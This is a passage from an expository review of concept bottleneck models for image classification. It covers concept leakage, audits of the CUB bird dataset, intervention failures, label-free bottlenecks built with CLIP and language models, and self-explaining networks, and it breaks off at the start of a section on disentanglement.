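In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) retrained the knee X-ray models with one concept instead of ten. For comparison, a predictor given the true value of that concept had a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50, even though they had to estimate the concept from the X-ray. Their error with all ten concepts was 0.42. The single score must have carried information about the grade that the concept itself doesn't contain. Models trained independently or sequentially mostly had errors close to those of the predictor given the true value.

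Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps for the bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg. Independently trained models had the same problem, so avoiding joint training didn't tie the concepts to the right parts of the image. Saliency maps are weak evidence, though, and the researchers concede that existing saliency methods may not suit bottleneck models.

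Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage without joint training. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer was always no, so the true concepts could not help tell odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network given only the two scores got odd or even right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

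The first network was never trained to tell odd from even. But its scores depend on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and a 9 lies closer to that boundary than a 0 does. The score for "is a 4" therefore roughly followed the direction in which the pictures vary most (correlation −0.72), and position along that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts that Mahinpei and colleagues drew at random leaked in the same way, and the leakage grew as they added more concepts.

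### How one score can encode two things

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a classifier for cats and dogs with two concepts, "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concepts can't separate them. The scores can, as these invented numbers show:

| Photograph | Fur | Tail | 100 × (fur − tail) | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
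| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 | −5 | 0.7% |
| Dog, after a person sets "fur" to 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 5 | 99.3% |

A person reads the first two rows as "has fur, has a tail". The label predictor multiplies the 0.05 difference between the scores by a large weight. In the last row, a person correctly confirms that the dog has fur, and the answer changes to "cat".

Joint training rewards this arrangement. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. If both concept scores were 0.95, the concept penalty would be 0.103. Lowering one of them to 0.90 raises the concept penalty to 0.157 but cuts the label penalty from 0.693, the value for a coin flip, to 0.007. This lowers the total penalty unless training weights concept errors about 13 times as heavily as label errors. Even then, a difference of 0.005 between the scores,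 with a weight of 1,000, would give the same answers and raise the concept penalty by only a tenth as much.

Researchers define this kind of leakage with mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A concept score ĉᵢ leaks information about the label y if it reveals more than the true concept cᵢ does:

I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)

If cats and dogs are equally common, the true value of "fur" gives no information about the label, while the score gives one full bit. Researchers can only estimate these quantities for real networks, so *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses artificial data in which the researchers control how much information leaks.

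An obvious remedy is to round the scores, so that the label predictor receives only yes or no. Havasi and colleagues compared such "hard" models with ordinary "soft" ones on CUB. Their model with the best concept accuracy predicts the concepts one at a time, using the image and its earlier predictions.

| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
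| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, one concept after another | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Getting all 112 concepts right is a strict test. A model with 97% accuracy on each concept would get all 112 right in only 3% of photographs if its errors were independent. Still, the first row shows that a model can identify species accurately while almost never getting every concept right.

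The two numbers in the last row are suspiciously close, which casts doubt on its apparent success. Every photograph of a species has the same attribute labels, so a model that recognises the species by any means can look up its attributes and get them all right whenever it gets the species right.

### How far the attributes go

In October 2026, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues investigated this suspicion in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They checked whether the label predictor used information from outside the concept scores and, separately, whether the scores depended on something other than the named attribute.

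They first found that Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels agree with the crowd workers' original labels on about 82% of pairs of photograph and concept. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain of raised agreement to just 84% and discarded almost half of the pairs. Some labels disagree because the bird's legs are hidden in the photograph, while the species label still records their colour. In species whose sexes look different, the majority vote erases the rarer plumage. Workers also made mistakes, such as describing the tail in a photograph that shows only a head.

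A model that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore match the species labels about 82% of the time. The bottleneck and concept embedding models in the audit matched them about 95% of the time. Some of the 18% disagreement is worker error, so an ideal observer might match more than 82% of them. But no observer could see a hidden leg, and a model that reports its colour correctly must have inferred it from other features.

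Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the attributes alone identify a species. They gave three kinds of classifier the workers' 112 labels for each photograph, so the classifiers didn't have to detect the attributes in the image. The best, a small neural network, named the right species 37.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so the attributes help a lot, but published bottleneck models exceed 70% accuracy.

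They do not treat 37.5% as a ceiling, because the labels are noisy and record only yes or no, whereas a network can register that a breast is slightly buff. The gap of more than 30 points is a reason to look for the source of the extra accuracy, but it doesn't by itself prove that anything is wrong.

Whether the concept list counts as complete also depends on the choice of labels. Havasi and colleagues treat CUB as complete because the majority-vote labels identify the species, while Saralajew and colleagues treat it as incomplete because what a worker could see in one photograph is usually not enough to identify it.

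### Predicting species from the scores alone

To find out whether a model uses information from outside its concept scores, the researchers froze the model, recorded its scores for every photograph, and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from those scores alone. If the model is more accurate than the probe, the difference may come from information that the user can't see. The table gives species accuracy in per cent.

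| Model | Training labels | Model itself | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | By species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Concept bottleneck model | By species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Concept embedding model | By photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| Concept bottleneck model | By photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |

For concept embedding models, which pass on 16 numbers per concept but show the user only one, the gap is 7.2 points with species labels and 15.3 points with labels for each photograph. A weak probe could also produce such a gap, so Saralajew and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the hidden numbers. Its accuracy was 75.0% with species labels and 68.6% with per-photograph labels, about the same as the models'. The hidden numbers therefore contain the missing information, and a linear probe can extract it.

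The ordinary bottleneck model has much smaller gaps, 3.6 points and 1.0 point. These may come partly from training its label predictor, but not the probe, together with the backbone.

Rounding the scores makes almost no difference with species labels, because 112 yes-or-no answers are more than enough to encode 200 species. With labels for each photograph, rounding lowers the concept embedding model's accuracy to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% obtained from the workers' labels. The ordinary bottleneck model stays at 52.1%, so its rounded answers still contain more information about the species than the workers' labels do.

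### Smaller and smaller patches

The probes show that concept scores contain a lot of information about the species, but not how that information gets into the scores. Saralajew and colleagues therefore built a model in which they could change one design choice at a time. For each concept, the model computes a separate feature vector at every position in the photograph, compares each vector's direction with a learned direction for that concept, and uses the highest similarity as the score. It learns only from concept labels, and a probe then predicts the species from the scores.

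The choice of receptive field mattered most. BagNets, whose features each depend on one small patch of the image, replaced the ResNet-50 backbone, whose features can depend on most or all of it.

| Backbone | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2% | 16% |

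With 33-pixel patches, concept accuracy falls by about 5 points and species accuracy by 29. Most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores therefore seems to come from areas larger than a single patch. Some of it may be legitimate evidence, since a wing pattern or a body shape can be wider than 33 pixels. The researchers also acknowledge that the two backbones differ in more than their receptive fields.

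Joint training gives cleaner evidence because the backbone stays the same. Training the 33-pixel model on species as well as concepts made its scores more useful for identifying species at the expense of describing the birds accurately. The probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Using one shared list of features for all concepts lowered both concept and species accuracy, so separate lists help. The magnitude of the feature vector can also raise many concept scores at once. In a further test on a standard bottleneck model, removing the influence of this magnitude and that of the weights barely changed concept accuracy (82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

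The researchers did not test every combination of these choices. For example, they tried joint training only with 33-pixel patches, so we can't tell exactly how much each cause contributes to a published model's accuracy. They also point out that the most restricted model's 43% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support. But that model learned from species labels, and when it learned from the workers' labels instead, the probe reached only 25%, so the match is less close than it seems.

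### Heads in place of wings

Small patches let the researchers trace each concept score to the patch that produced it. They compared these patches with CUB's part marks, which the model never received in training. A score passed the test if its patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right part in an image 224 pixels wide. The test covered only concepts that the model correctly recognised and whose body part was visible.

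| Body part of the concept | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With species labels, the model mostly predicts the colour of a belly, wing or tail from the bird's head. The head is the best clue to the species, and all photographs of a species share the same labels, so identifying the species is enough to predict them. The test is also easier for heads, because the marks for beak, crown, eyes and throat lie close together, but that can't explain the difference between the two columns, which use the same marks. With labels for each photograph, the model relies less on the head, but it still almost never finds tails and legs.

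Small receptive fields make a bottleneck model easier to check, but they don't ensure that its concepts correspond to the features they are named after. A BagNet can show exactly which patch it used as evidence for "yellow belly", but that patch may contain the bird's eye instead of its belly.

The last test also works for models without small patches. The researchers blurred the body part that belongs to a concept and measured how far the concept's score fell, then did the same with a random area or an unrelated part as a control. In the restricted model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the score by 0.437, which was 0.355 more than blurring a random area. In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.034, only 0.017 more than for a random area and 0.003 more than for an unrelated part. Because the scales differ, each drop should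 be compared only with the controls for the same model.

The small drop in the concept embedding model may partly reflect how little probabilities near 1 change when the evidence weakens. If the evidence for a concept falls from log-odds of 6 to 4, the probability only falls from 0.998 to 0.982. The blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of these cases, but a user who checked the concept probabilities to find out why would see almost no difference.

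The restricted model's good result also needs qualifying, because its scores respond to local evidence mostly on the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of those parts' concepts by only 0.135.

All of this comes from one dataset, and Saralajew and colleagues don't claim that their figures hold for others. The figures may well differ for the knee X-rays, which radiologists judged image by image.

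### What happens to corrections

Poor grounding makes the explanation misleading, and it can also cause a user's accurate correction to push the model toward the wrong label. Suppose the score for "yellow belly" actually tracks the head of a goldfinch. During training, the label predictor receives high scores mainly for goldfinches, so it learns to treat a high score as evidence for that species. A user then looks at a different species with a yellow belly, finds a score of 0.1 and corrects it to 1. She is right about the belly, but the new score pushes the label predictor toward "goldfinch" because that is what a high score indicated during training.

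Saralajew and colleagues make this argument without testing interventions. Havasi and colleagues tested them and found that soft models trained jointly or sequentially got worse as people supplied the true values of more concepts. Those corrections erased the leaked information that the label predictor relied on.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can spoil interventions but argues that it doesn't have to. His example is a model with only 22 CUB concepts and 500 extra unnamed units. It named the species correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained model that had only the 22 concepts. Its concept scores were about as accurate as the other model's, and it improved when people corrected those scores. He sees no argument for the less accurate model, because the 22 concepts give at best a partial explanation in both cases.

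He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let r stand for the extra units, x for the image, and c for the true concepts. I(a; b | d) is the amount that b reveals about a to someone who already knows d. The first condition, sufficiency, is

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

so the extra units contain everything about the label that the concepts leave out. The second, localisation, requires that each concept's own score, which a person can overwrite, carries that concept's contribution to the label, so that it isn't spread over the extra units. To encourage both, he adds a penalty for wrong answers after software has replaced all concept scores with their true values. Without this penalty, several leaky models hardly responded to corrections at all.

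With the penalty, the large model also used the concepts much as the model without leakage did. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average. Two models without leakage that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a leaky model without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the model without leakage.

These results show that a model with leakage can still be accurate and benefit from corrections. They don't show that the scores are grounded, because he didn't measure which part of the photograph a score depends on. In one experiment, he applied the penalty to 22 units of an otherwise ordinary network without training them to predict the concepts, and the network still responded well to corrections. Responding well to corrections is therefore weak evidence about what an uncorrected score means.

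*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, shows that his two conditions are not enough. It constructs a case in which a correct intervention does great damage. In a version with simple numbers, the label is y = c + 10u, where c is a listed concept, u is a fact missing from the list, and both are 0 or 1. An extra unit records whether the model's score for c agrees with u, and the label predictor works out u from that score and the extra unit.

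Suppose c is 1 and u is 0, so the correct output is 1. The model scores c as 0, which matches u, so the extra unit records "agree". The label predictor correctly infers that u is 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. A person then corrects c to 1. The extra unit still records "agree", so the label predictor infers that u is 1 and outputs 11, an error of 10. Verghese and colleagues prove that the damage from such a correction can be arbitrarily large, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost perfectly.

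They also tested models with 50 CUB concepts, since real networks may not behave like this construction, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the models did better once all 50 were correct, but in 91.2% of the orders there was a point along the way where they did worse on average than with no corrections. A second penalty, for any single correction that makes the prediction worse, lowered this to 51.4% with almost no change in accuracy. The harm was usually small, and the second penalty cut its average peak by more than 90%. Still, few users would check all 50 concepts, so most would stop partway.

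### Concepts defined by pictures

Another reply is to make the meaning of each concept visible. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, ICML, 2026) combines bottlenecks with prototypes. The model cuts an image into parts and compares each part with learned prototypes, each of which has a picture and a list of concepts. It then gives the part the concepts of the prototypes it resembles. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", a part counts as red when it resembles either of their pictures.

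To keep each picture true to its prototype, the software projects the prototype onto a real training example halfway through training, much as ProtoPNet does. It also recomputes the prototype's features from its picture, so they can't contain anything that the picture lacks. A person can then correct mistakes in the table of pictures and concepts. In a test with coloured digits, the researchers deliberately mislabelled 30% of the 3s and 4s in training. Correcting the faulty table entries afterwards raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

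On CUB, the new model identified the species correctly in 63.4% of photos, compared with 63.6% for an ordinary bottleneck and 64.5% for an opaque network, so predicting concepts through prototypes barely reduced accuracy. But the CUB version lacks most of what makes the idea attractive. It treats the whole photograph as a single part, so a prototype for "yellow belly" is an entire bird. It also works on features from a network already trained to recognise the species and the concepts, so its guarantee applies to lists of numbers rather than to pictures. The example tables in the paper show faces, digits and simple solids, but no birds.

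The model has 350 prototypes for 200 species, so many prototypes may each stand for a species. That would fit the paper's finding that having a person correct one concept helps far more on CUB than on faces. After a correction, the model can rule out every prototype that disagrees with it, which changes other concepts too. Colamonaco and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the strong correlations between bird attributes, and copying labels across a whole species produces such correlations.

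## Label-free bottlenecks: concepts named by a language model

The bottleneck models described so far depend on people who label training images with concepts. This is feasible for a few thousand bird photographs but much harder for ImageNet, which has more than a million training photographs. Label-free bottlenecks use two pretrained networks instead. Knab and colleagues distinguish between choosing concepts and specifying what they mean, on the one hand, and detecting them in an image, on the other. In a label-free model, a language model does the first and a vision-language model does the second.

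### Scoring an image against a phrase

Most of these methods use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two encoders. One turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a phrase into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained both on captioned images, so that each image's list points in nearly the same direction as the list for its own caption and away from those for other captions. The match between an image x and a phrase t is then the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

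score(x, t) = cos(E_image(x), E_text(t))

In a made-up example with two numbers per embedding, a photograph is represented by (0.6, 0.8), "red head" by (0.8, 0.6) and "webbed feet" by (1, 0). The dot products give the photograph a score of 0.96 for "red head" and 0.6 for "webbed feet". Nobody has to label the photograph, and adding a concept only requires typing a phrase.

These scores are harder to interpret than a person's yes or no. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) rescales them for each concept, so that the lowest score in the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A score of 0.9 then means that the image matches the phrase almost as well as the best training image does, which doesn't guarantee that the thing is in the picture. The paper also notes that vision-language models entangle related concepts, so their scores tend to rise together. CLIP learned from captions of whole pictures, so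 its training didn't require the score for "red head" to depend on the head.

### From class names to a bottleneck

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues built the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet this way. They asked the language model GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. The second of these is context, so some of the concepts describe the surroundings on purpose.

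Software then filters the answers, deleting phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close in meaning to a class name, near-duplicates, and phrases that CLIP never scores highly on the training images. Without the rule about class names, an explanation could be circular, such as classifying a picture as a cat because it contains the concept "cat".

Next, the software learns a matrix W_c that turns the backbone's features f(x) into one score per concept, W_c f(x). The backbone can be any trained network and stays unchanged. For each concept, the software compares these scores across all training images with CLIP's scores for the concept's phrase. It rescales both sets to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubes them, and adjusts W_c to maximise the cosine similarity between them. Cubing turns a value of 3 into 27 but leaves 1 as it is, so the images that match the phrase best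 count most. The software then drops any concept whose cosine similarity on held-out images is below 0.45.

The last step fits a linear label predictor with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 concepts per class. On ImageNet, the model reaches 71.95% accuracy with 4,505 concepts. The original ResNet-50 reaches 76.13%, or 74.35% with an equally sparse last layer, so the concepts account for 2.4 points of the drop. On CUB, the model reaches 74.3% with 211 concepts, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. Building a model takes at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

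The readable last layer was useful for correcting errors. The model misclassified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because it gave "a hat" a score of 2.70. Setting that score to zero corrected the answer. Oikarinen and colleagues also changed ten of the label predictor's 4.5 million weights by hand, which corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct ones wrong.

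When they switched off the filters one at a time, ImageNet accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of its usual value. Accuracy therefore hardly depended on which phrases were in the list, which may point to a problem.

### Post-hoc bottlenecks and LaBo

*Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) had already converted trained networks into bottleneck models by giving each concept a direction in the latent space. The direction for "stripes" can come from labelled pictures with and without stripes, or from CLIP's text encoder. The concept score measures how far an image's features extend in that direction. In Oikarinen and colleagues' comparison, this method reached 59.6% accuracy on CUB with an expert's concepts and the same backbone as the label-free model. A hybrid version adds a side channel from the backbone to the label predictor. According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept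 Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), this preserves accuracy but makes the explanation less faithful.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduced LaBo, which uses CLIP's scores directly and trains only the label predictor. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about each class, and a second language model splits them into short phrases. LaBo then selects phrases that each match few classes but together cover most of what GPT-3 wrote. Across eleven datasets, LaBo averaged 85.7% accuracy with all the training images, while a linear classifier on CLIP's image features averaged 87.4%. With one training image per class, LaBo reached 63.4% and the linear classifier 51.7%, because LaBo's weights start out linking each class to the phrases drawn from GPT-3's sentences about it.

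LaBo reaches 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet, twelve points above the label-free model, but it uses a much larger backbone. It also uses far more concepts, usually 50 per class, which comes to 10,000 phrases for a dataset of 200 bird species.

### Random words in place of concepts

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, tested whether the phrases had to make sense by replacing GPT-3's bird attributes with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. With 512 phrases, the random ones were as accurate as GPT-3's for identifying birds. With 256 they were still competitive, but with 64 their accuracy dropped sharply. Phrases such as "red wings" and "yellow wings" were less accurate than random words when there were many phrases and more accurate when there were few.

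*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested bottlenecks that used nonsense strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts, and others that used the vocabulary of an encyclopedia article on Roman law. Both kinds classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose a backbone has two features, z₁ and z₂, and the difference z₁ − z₂ separates the classes. The bottleneck offers only two scores, which have nothing to do with the task:

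"loud music" = z₁ + 2z₂

"fifth" = 3z₁ + z₂

The label predictor can still recover the difference exactly, because 0.6 × "fifth" − 0.8 × "loud music" = z₁ − z₂. Two scores that combine z₁ and z₂ in different proportions are enough to recover both numbers. Similarly, the scores for 512 phrases preserve everything in CLIP's 512 image features if the phrases point in sufficiently different directions. Phrases that point in similar directions, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", preserve less.

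In matrix form, the label predictor W_F receives W_c f(x) and computes W_F W_c f(x). Two matrices in a row are equivalent to one, so the model is a linear classifier on the backbone's features with concept names attached in the middle. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved how quickly this happens when the concept directions are random. If w holds the weights of any linear classifier on d features, a classifier on k random concepts can imitate it with an expected squared error of at most

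λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. With 1,024 random concepts, the limit is half of what it would be with none, and with 2,048 it is zero. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts, more than twice as many as it would need. On CUB it has 211 concepts for 512 features, so there the theorem leaves room for some loss.

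The theorem implies that a model could be just as accurate if a score named "red head" ignored red heads, so high accuracy is no evidence that the names are right. It doesn't show that the score does ignore them. It also assumes that each class may use every concept, whereas the label-free model allows each class about 30.

Tapli and colleagues suggest putting a non-linear step (a ReLU) inside the concept predictor, so that the matrices no longer merge. With this change, replacing sensible concepts with nonsense lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, from 85.5% to roughly 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing. A vision-language model's score for a meaningless string varies with what is in the picture, and the label predictor can use that variation.

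They also propose a test to run before training. The test converts an image's 100 highest concept scores into probabilities with a softmax and computes their entropy, which is 4.61 if all the probabilities are equal and lower if a few concepts stand out. On ImageNet100, GPT-3's concepts averaged 3.66 and random strings 4.57. On CUB, a dataset of bird photographs, attributes written by people averaged 4.31 and terms from Roman law 4.49. The vision-language model therefore singled out bird attributes only slightly more clearly than legal terms.

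### Five concepts per class

Random directions need numbers to succeed, so Srivastava and colleagues limit how many concepts each class can use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[W_ij ≠ 0]

Here C is the number of classes, W_ij is the weight of concept j for class i, and the bracket equals 1 if that weight isn't zero and 0 if it is. They recommend comparing models at an NEC of 5, since a person can check five concepts.

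Their own model, VLG-CBM, takes its concept labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a given phrase. An image is labeled with a concept if the detector finds a matching box with enough confidence. Concepts that never get a box, such as "loud music", are removed. Training also uses crops of the boxes, so the model trains on some concepts without their surroundings. The table gives accuracy in per cent with five concepts per class.

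| Dataset and backbone | Random directions | LaBo | Label-free | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 | – | 60.3 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 | 24.3 | 52.9 | 59.7 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9 | – | 53.5 | 75.8 |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4 | 42.0 | 31.4 | 60.4 |

On ImageNet, the limit lowers the label-free model's accuracy from 72.0% to 60.3%, but the model still beats random directions by 19 points, so its concepts carry some useful meaning there. VLG-CBM is only three points less accurate than the original ResNet-50.

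In the third row, random directions beat the label-free model by 15 points, probably because the ResNet-18 had already learned to recognise these 200 species. If its features separate the species well, a handful of random directions out of the 512 available can do so too. Limiting a model to five concepts therefore doesn't ensure that their names matter, and VLG-CBM's 75.8% on birds is only 7 points above the score for random directions.

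Listing a model's top five concepts is not equivalent to limiting how many it uses, because the remaining concepts can still change its answers. When Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights for each species, 49% of the label-free model's answers changed, as did 81% of LaBo's but only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's.

VLG-CBM's concept labels partly encode the species, much as CUB's majority-vote labels do. For each training image, the software uses the detector to look only for the concepts that GPT-3 listed for that image's class. If "red head" isn't on a species' list, the label is "absent" even when the bird's head is red.

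### Removing the evidence

In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the scores depend on the right part of the picture. They drew boxes around the parts that concepts refer to, blacked out the pixels inside, and recomputed the scores. If a score for "black beak" depends on the beak, it should drop sharply. The table shows how much of the score remained on average.

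| Model | CUB | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free | 87% | 94% |
| VLG-CBM | 90% | 99% |
| Jeon and colleagues' model | 79% | 88% |

These percentages overstate the problem somewhat, because Jeon and colleagues first converted the scores into values between 0 and 1. On CUB, the label-free model's average score fell from about 0.86 to 0.75, a drop in log-odds from 1.8 to 1.1. So the beak provides a noticeable part of the evidence for "black beak", but most of it comes from elsewhere. Surprisingly, VLG-CBM did worse than the label-free model, even though it learned from boxes. Its training uses the boxes to determine which concepts an image has, but apart from the crops, nothing in training ties a score to the area inside the box.

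Jeon and colleagues' model ties each concept's score to matching regions of the image. CLIP scores small patches of each image against the concepts, and the model learns a prototype for each concept from the patches that match. A penalty then pushes the concept's score to depend on regions that resemble its prototype. This helps, but on bird images four fifths of the score still remains.

They also asked GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, whether the concepts that contributed most to each decision were visible in the photograph. On CUB, it judged that 45% of the label-free model's top concepts were visible, compared with 68% of VLG-CBM's and 77% of their own model's. The 45% figure may be too low, because the label-free model often relies on the absence of a feature, such as a rosy breast, and a judge that only checks whether the feature is visible would count that as an error.

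CLIP can also locate concepts correctly within an image. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), the strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of photographs of indigo buntings. For "a red face", which the species lacks, the figure was 1.7%. But this result covers only one species, and the body is the easiest part to locate.

### Machines as annotators

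*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares machine-made concept labels with human ones. Every model used the same concept names, so a poor list of concepts from a language model couldn't affect the results. The three annotators were CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. In the table, the first number is precision, the share of the annotator's positive answers that are correct, and the second is recall, the share of the concepts present that the annotator finds. Both are averages over concepts.

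| Annotator | Drawn 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Results are worst on the simplest pictures, computer-drawn scenes whose concepts are plain colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that these scenes look too different from the photographs the annotators trained on. The bird results look excellent, but CUB assigns its labels to whole species, so an annotator that agrees with them almost perfectly must also match labels for parts that aren't visible in the image.

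Poor concept labels did little harm to the final answers. On the celebrity photographs, where the task was to predict gender, the label-free model had an F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a bottleneck trained on human labels. Its concepts scored much lower, 0.41 against 0.75, on a measure of how well a model ranks images that have a concept above those that don't. On CUB, the two models were about equal at predicting species (0.68 and 0.69), but the label-free model's concepts scored 0.25 against 0.91. A concept score of 0.5 should mean guessing, so values below it are odd, and the order of the models is more trustworthy than the numbers.

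All three annotators are weak by the standards of 2026. Debole and colleagues left out larger ones because of the compute they require, but expected they might label better. Stronger encoders have raised accuracy. In Tapli and colleagues' tests on ImageNet100, replacing a ResNet backbone with the newer Perception Encoder, while keeping the same vision-language model (SigLIP), raised their bottleneck's accuracy from 90.1% to 96.1%, 0.4 points below a direct classifier on the same features. But nonsense concepts can also raise accuracy, so this gain doesn't show that the concepts are better.

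Improvements in matching concept scores to the right image regions have come mainly from changes to training. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) retrains the last stage of CLIP's image encoder and scores concepts at each position of a 7-by-7 grid. Its model had the highest localisation score of those compared on all six datasets with marked regions, including 76.2% on CUB.

Even perfect annotation would solve only part of the problem, because correctly labeling a concept as present doesn't force the network to look at it. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, for example, a model trained on whole-species labels used the bird's head instead of its body, wings and tail.

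## Concepts discovered without labels

The bottlenecks described so far start with a list of concepts that a person or a language model wrote without information about what the network could detect. Some models instead learn units from the data, and people try to name them afterwards. This removes the need for labels, but a unit that is useful for describing images may not be one that a person would recognise.

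### Self-explaining neural networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from a weighted sum of readable columns and loosened it in two ways. The weights can change from one input to the next, and learned concepts take the place of the columns:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is the score of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its weight for the input x. Neural networks compute both, and the explanation is the list of scores and weights.

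Without further limits, this formula explains nothing. If h₁(x) were always 1, θ₁(x) could be any deep network, and the explanation would be a single opaque number. Training therefore includes a stability penalty, which pushes each θᵢ to behave like an ordinary weight. Suppose a model has one concept and sets θ = h, so that its output is h². At h = 3 the stated weight is 3, so raising h by 0.1 should add 0.3 to the output. In fact the output rises from 9 to 9.61, about twice as much. With θ fixed at 3, the rise would be exactly 0.3. For a full network, the penalty is

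‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

where ∇ₓf(x) describes how the output responds to small changes in each pixel, and Jₕ(x) describes how each concept score does. The weights of a B-cos network hold only for the image that produced them, while this penalty pushes the weights to hold for similar images too.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola learn the concepts by adding a decoder that has to reconstruct the image from the concept scores, and by encouraging the model to use few concepts per image. They also want each concept to have a meaning people understand at once, but the training doesn't enforce this. They call this requirement "more subjective" and address it only by showing the training images with the highest scores for each concept.

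The model was about 99% accurate on handwritten digits, and one of its concepts seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s. It was 78.6% accurate on CIFAR-10's small photographs, where its concepts were mostly dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. It misclassified one deer as a ship, apparently because the blue background counted against "deer". A person can follow that explanation, but its concepts have little to do with deer.

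### Why images alone can't single out the factors

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that better training alone cannot solve the problem. They studied disentanglement, which means learning a description in which each number varies with one factor behind the data, such as the size of an object.

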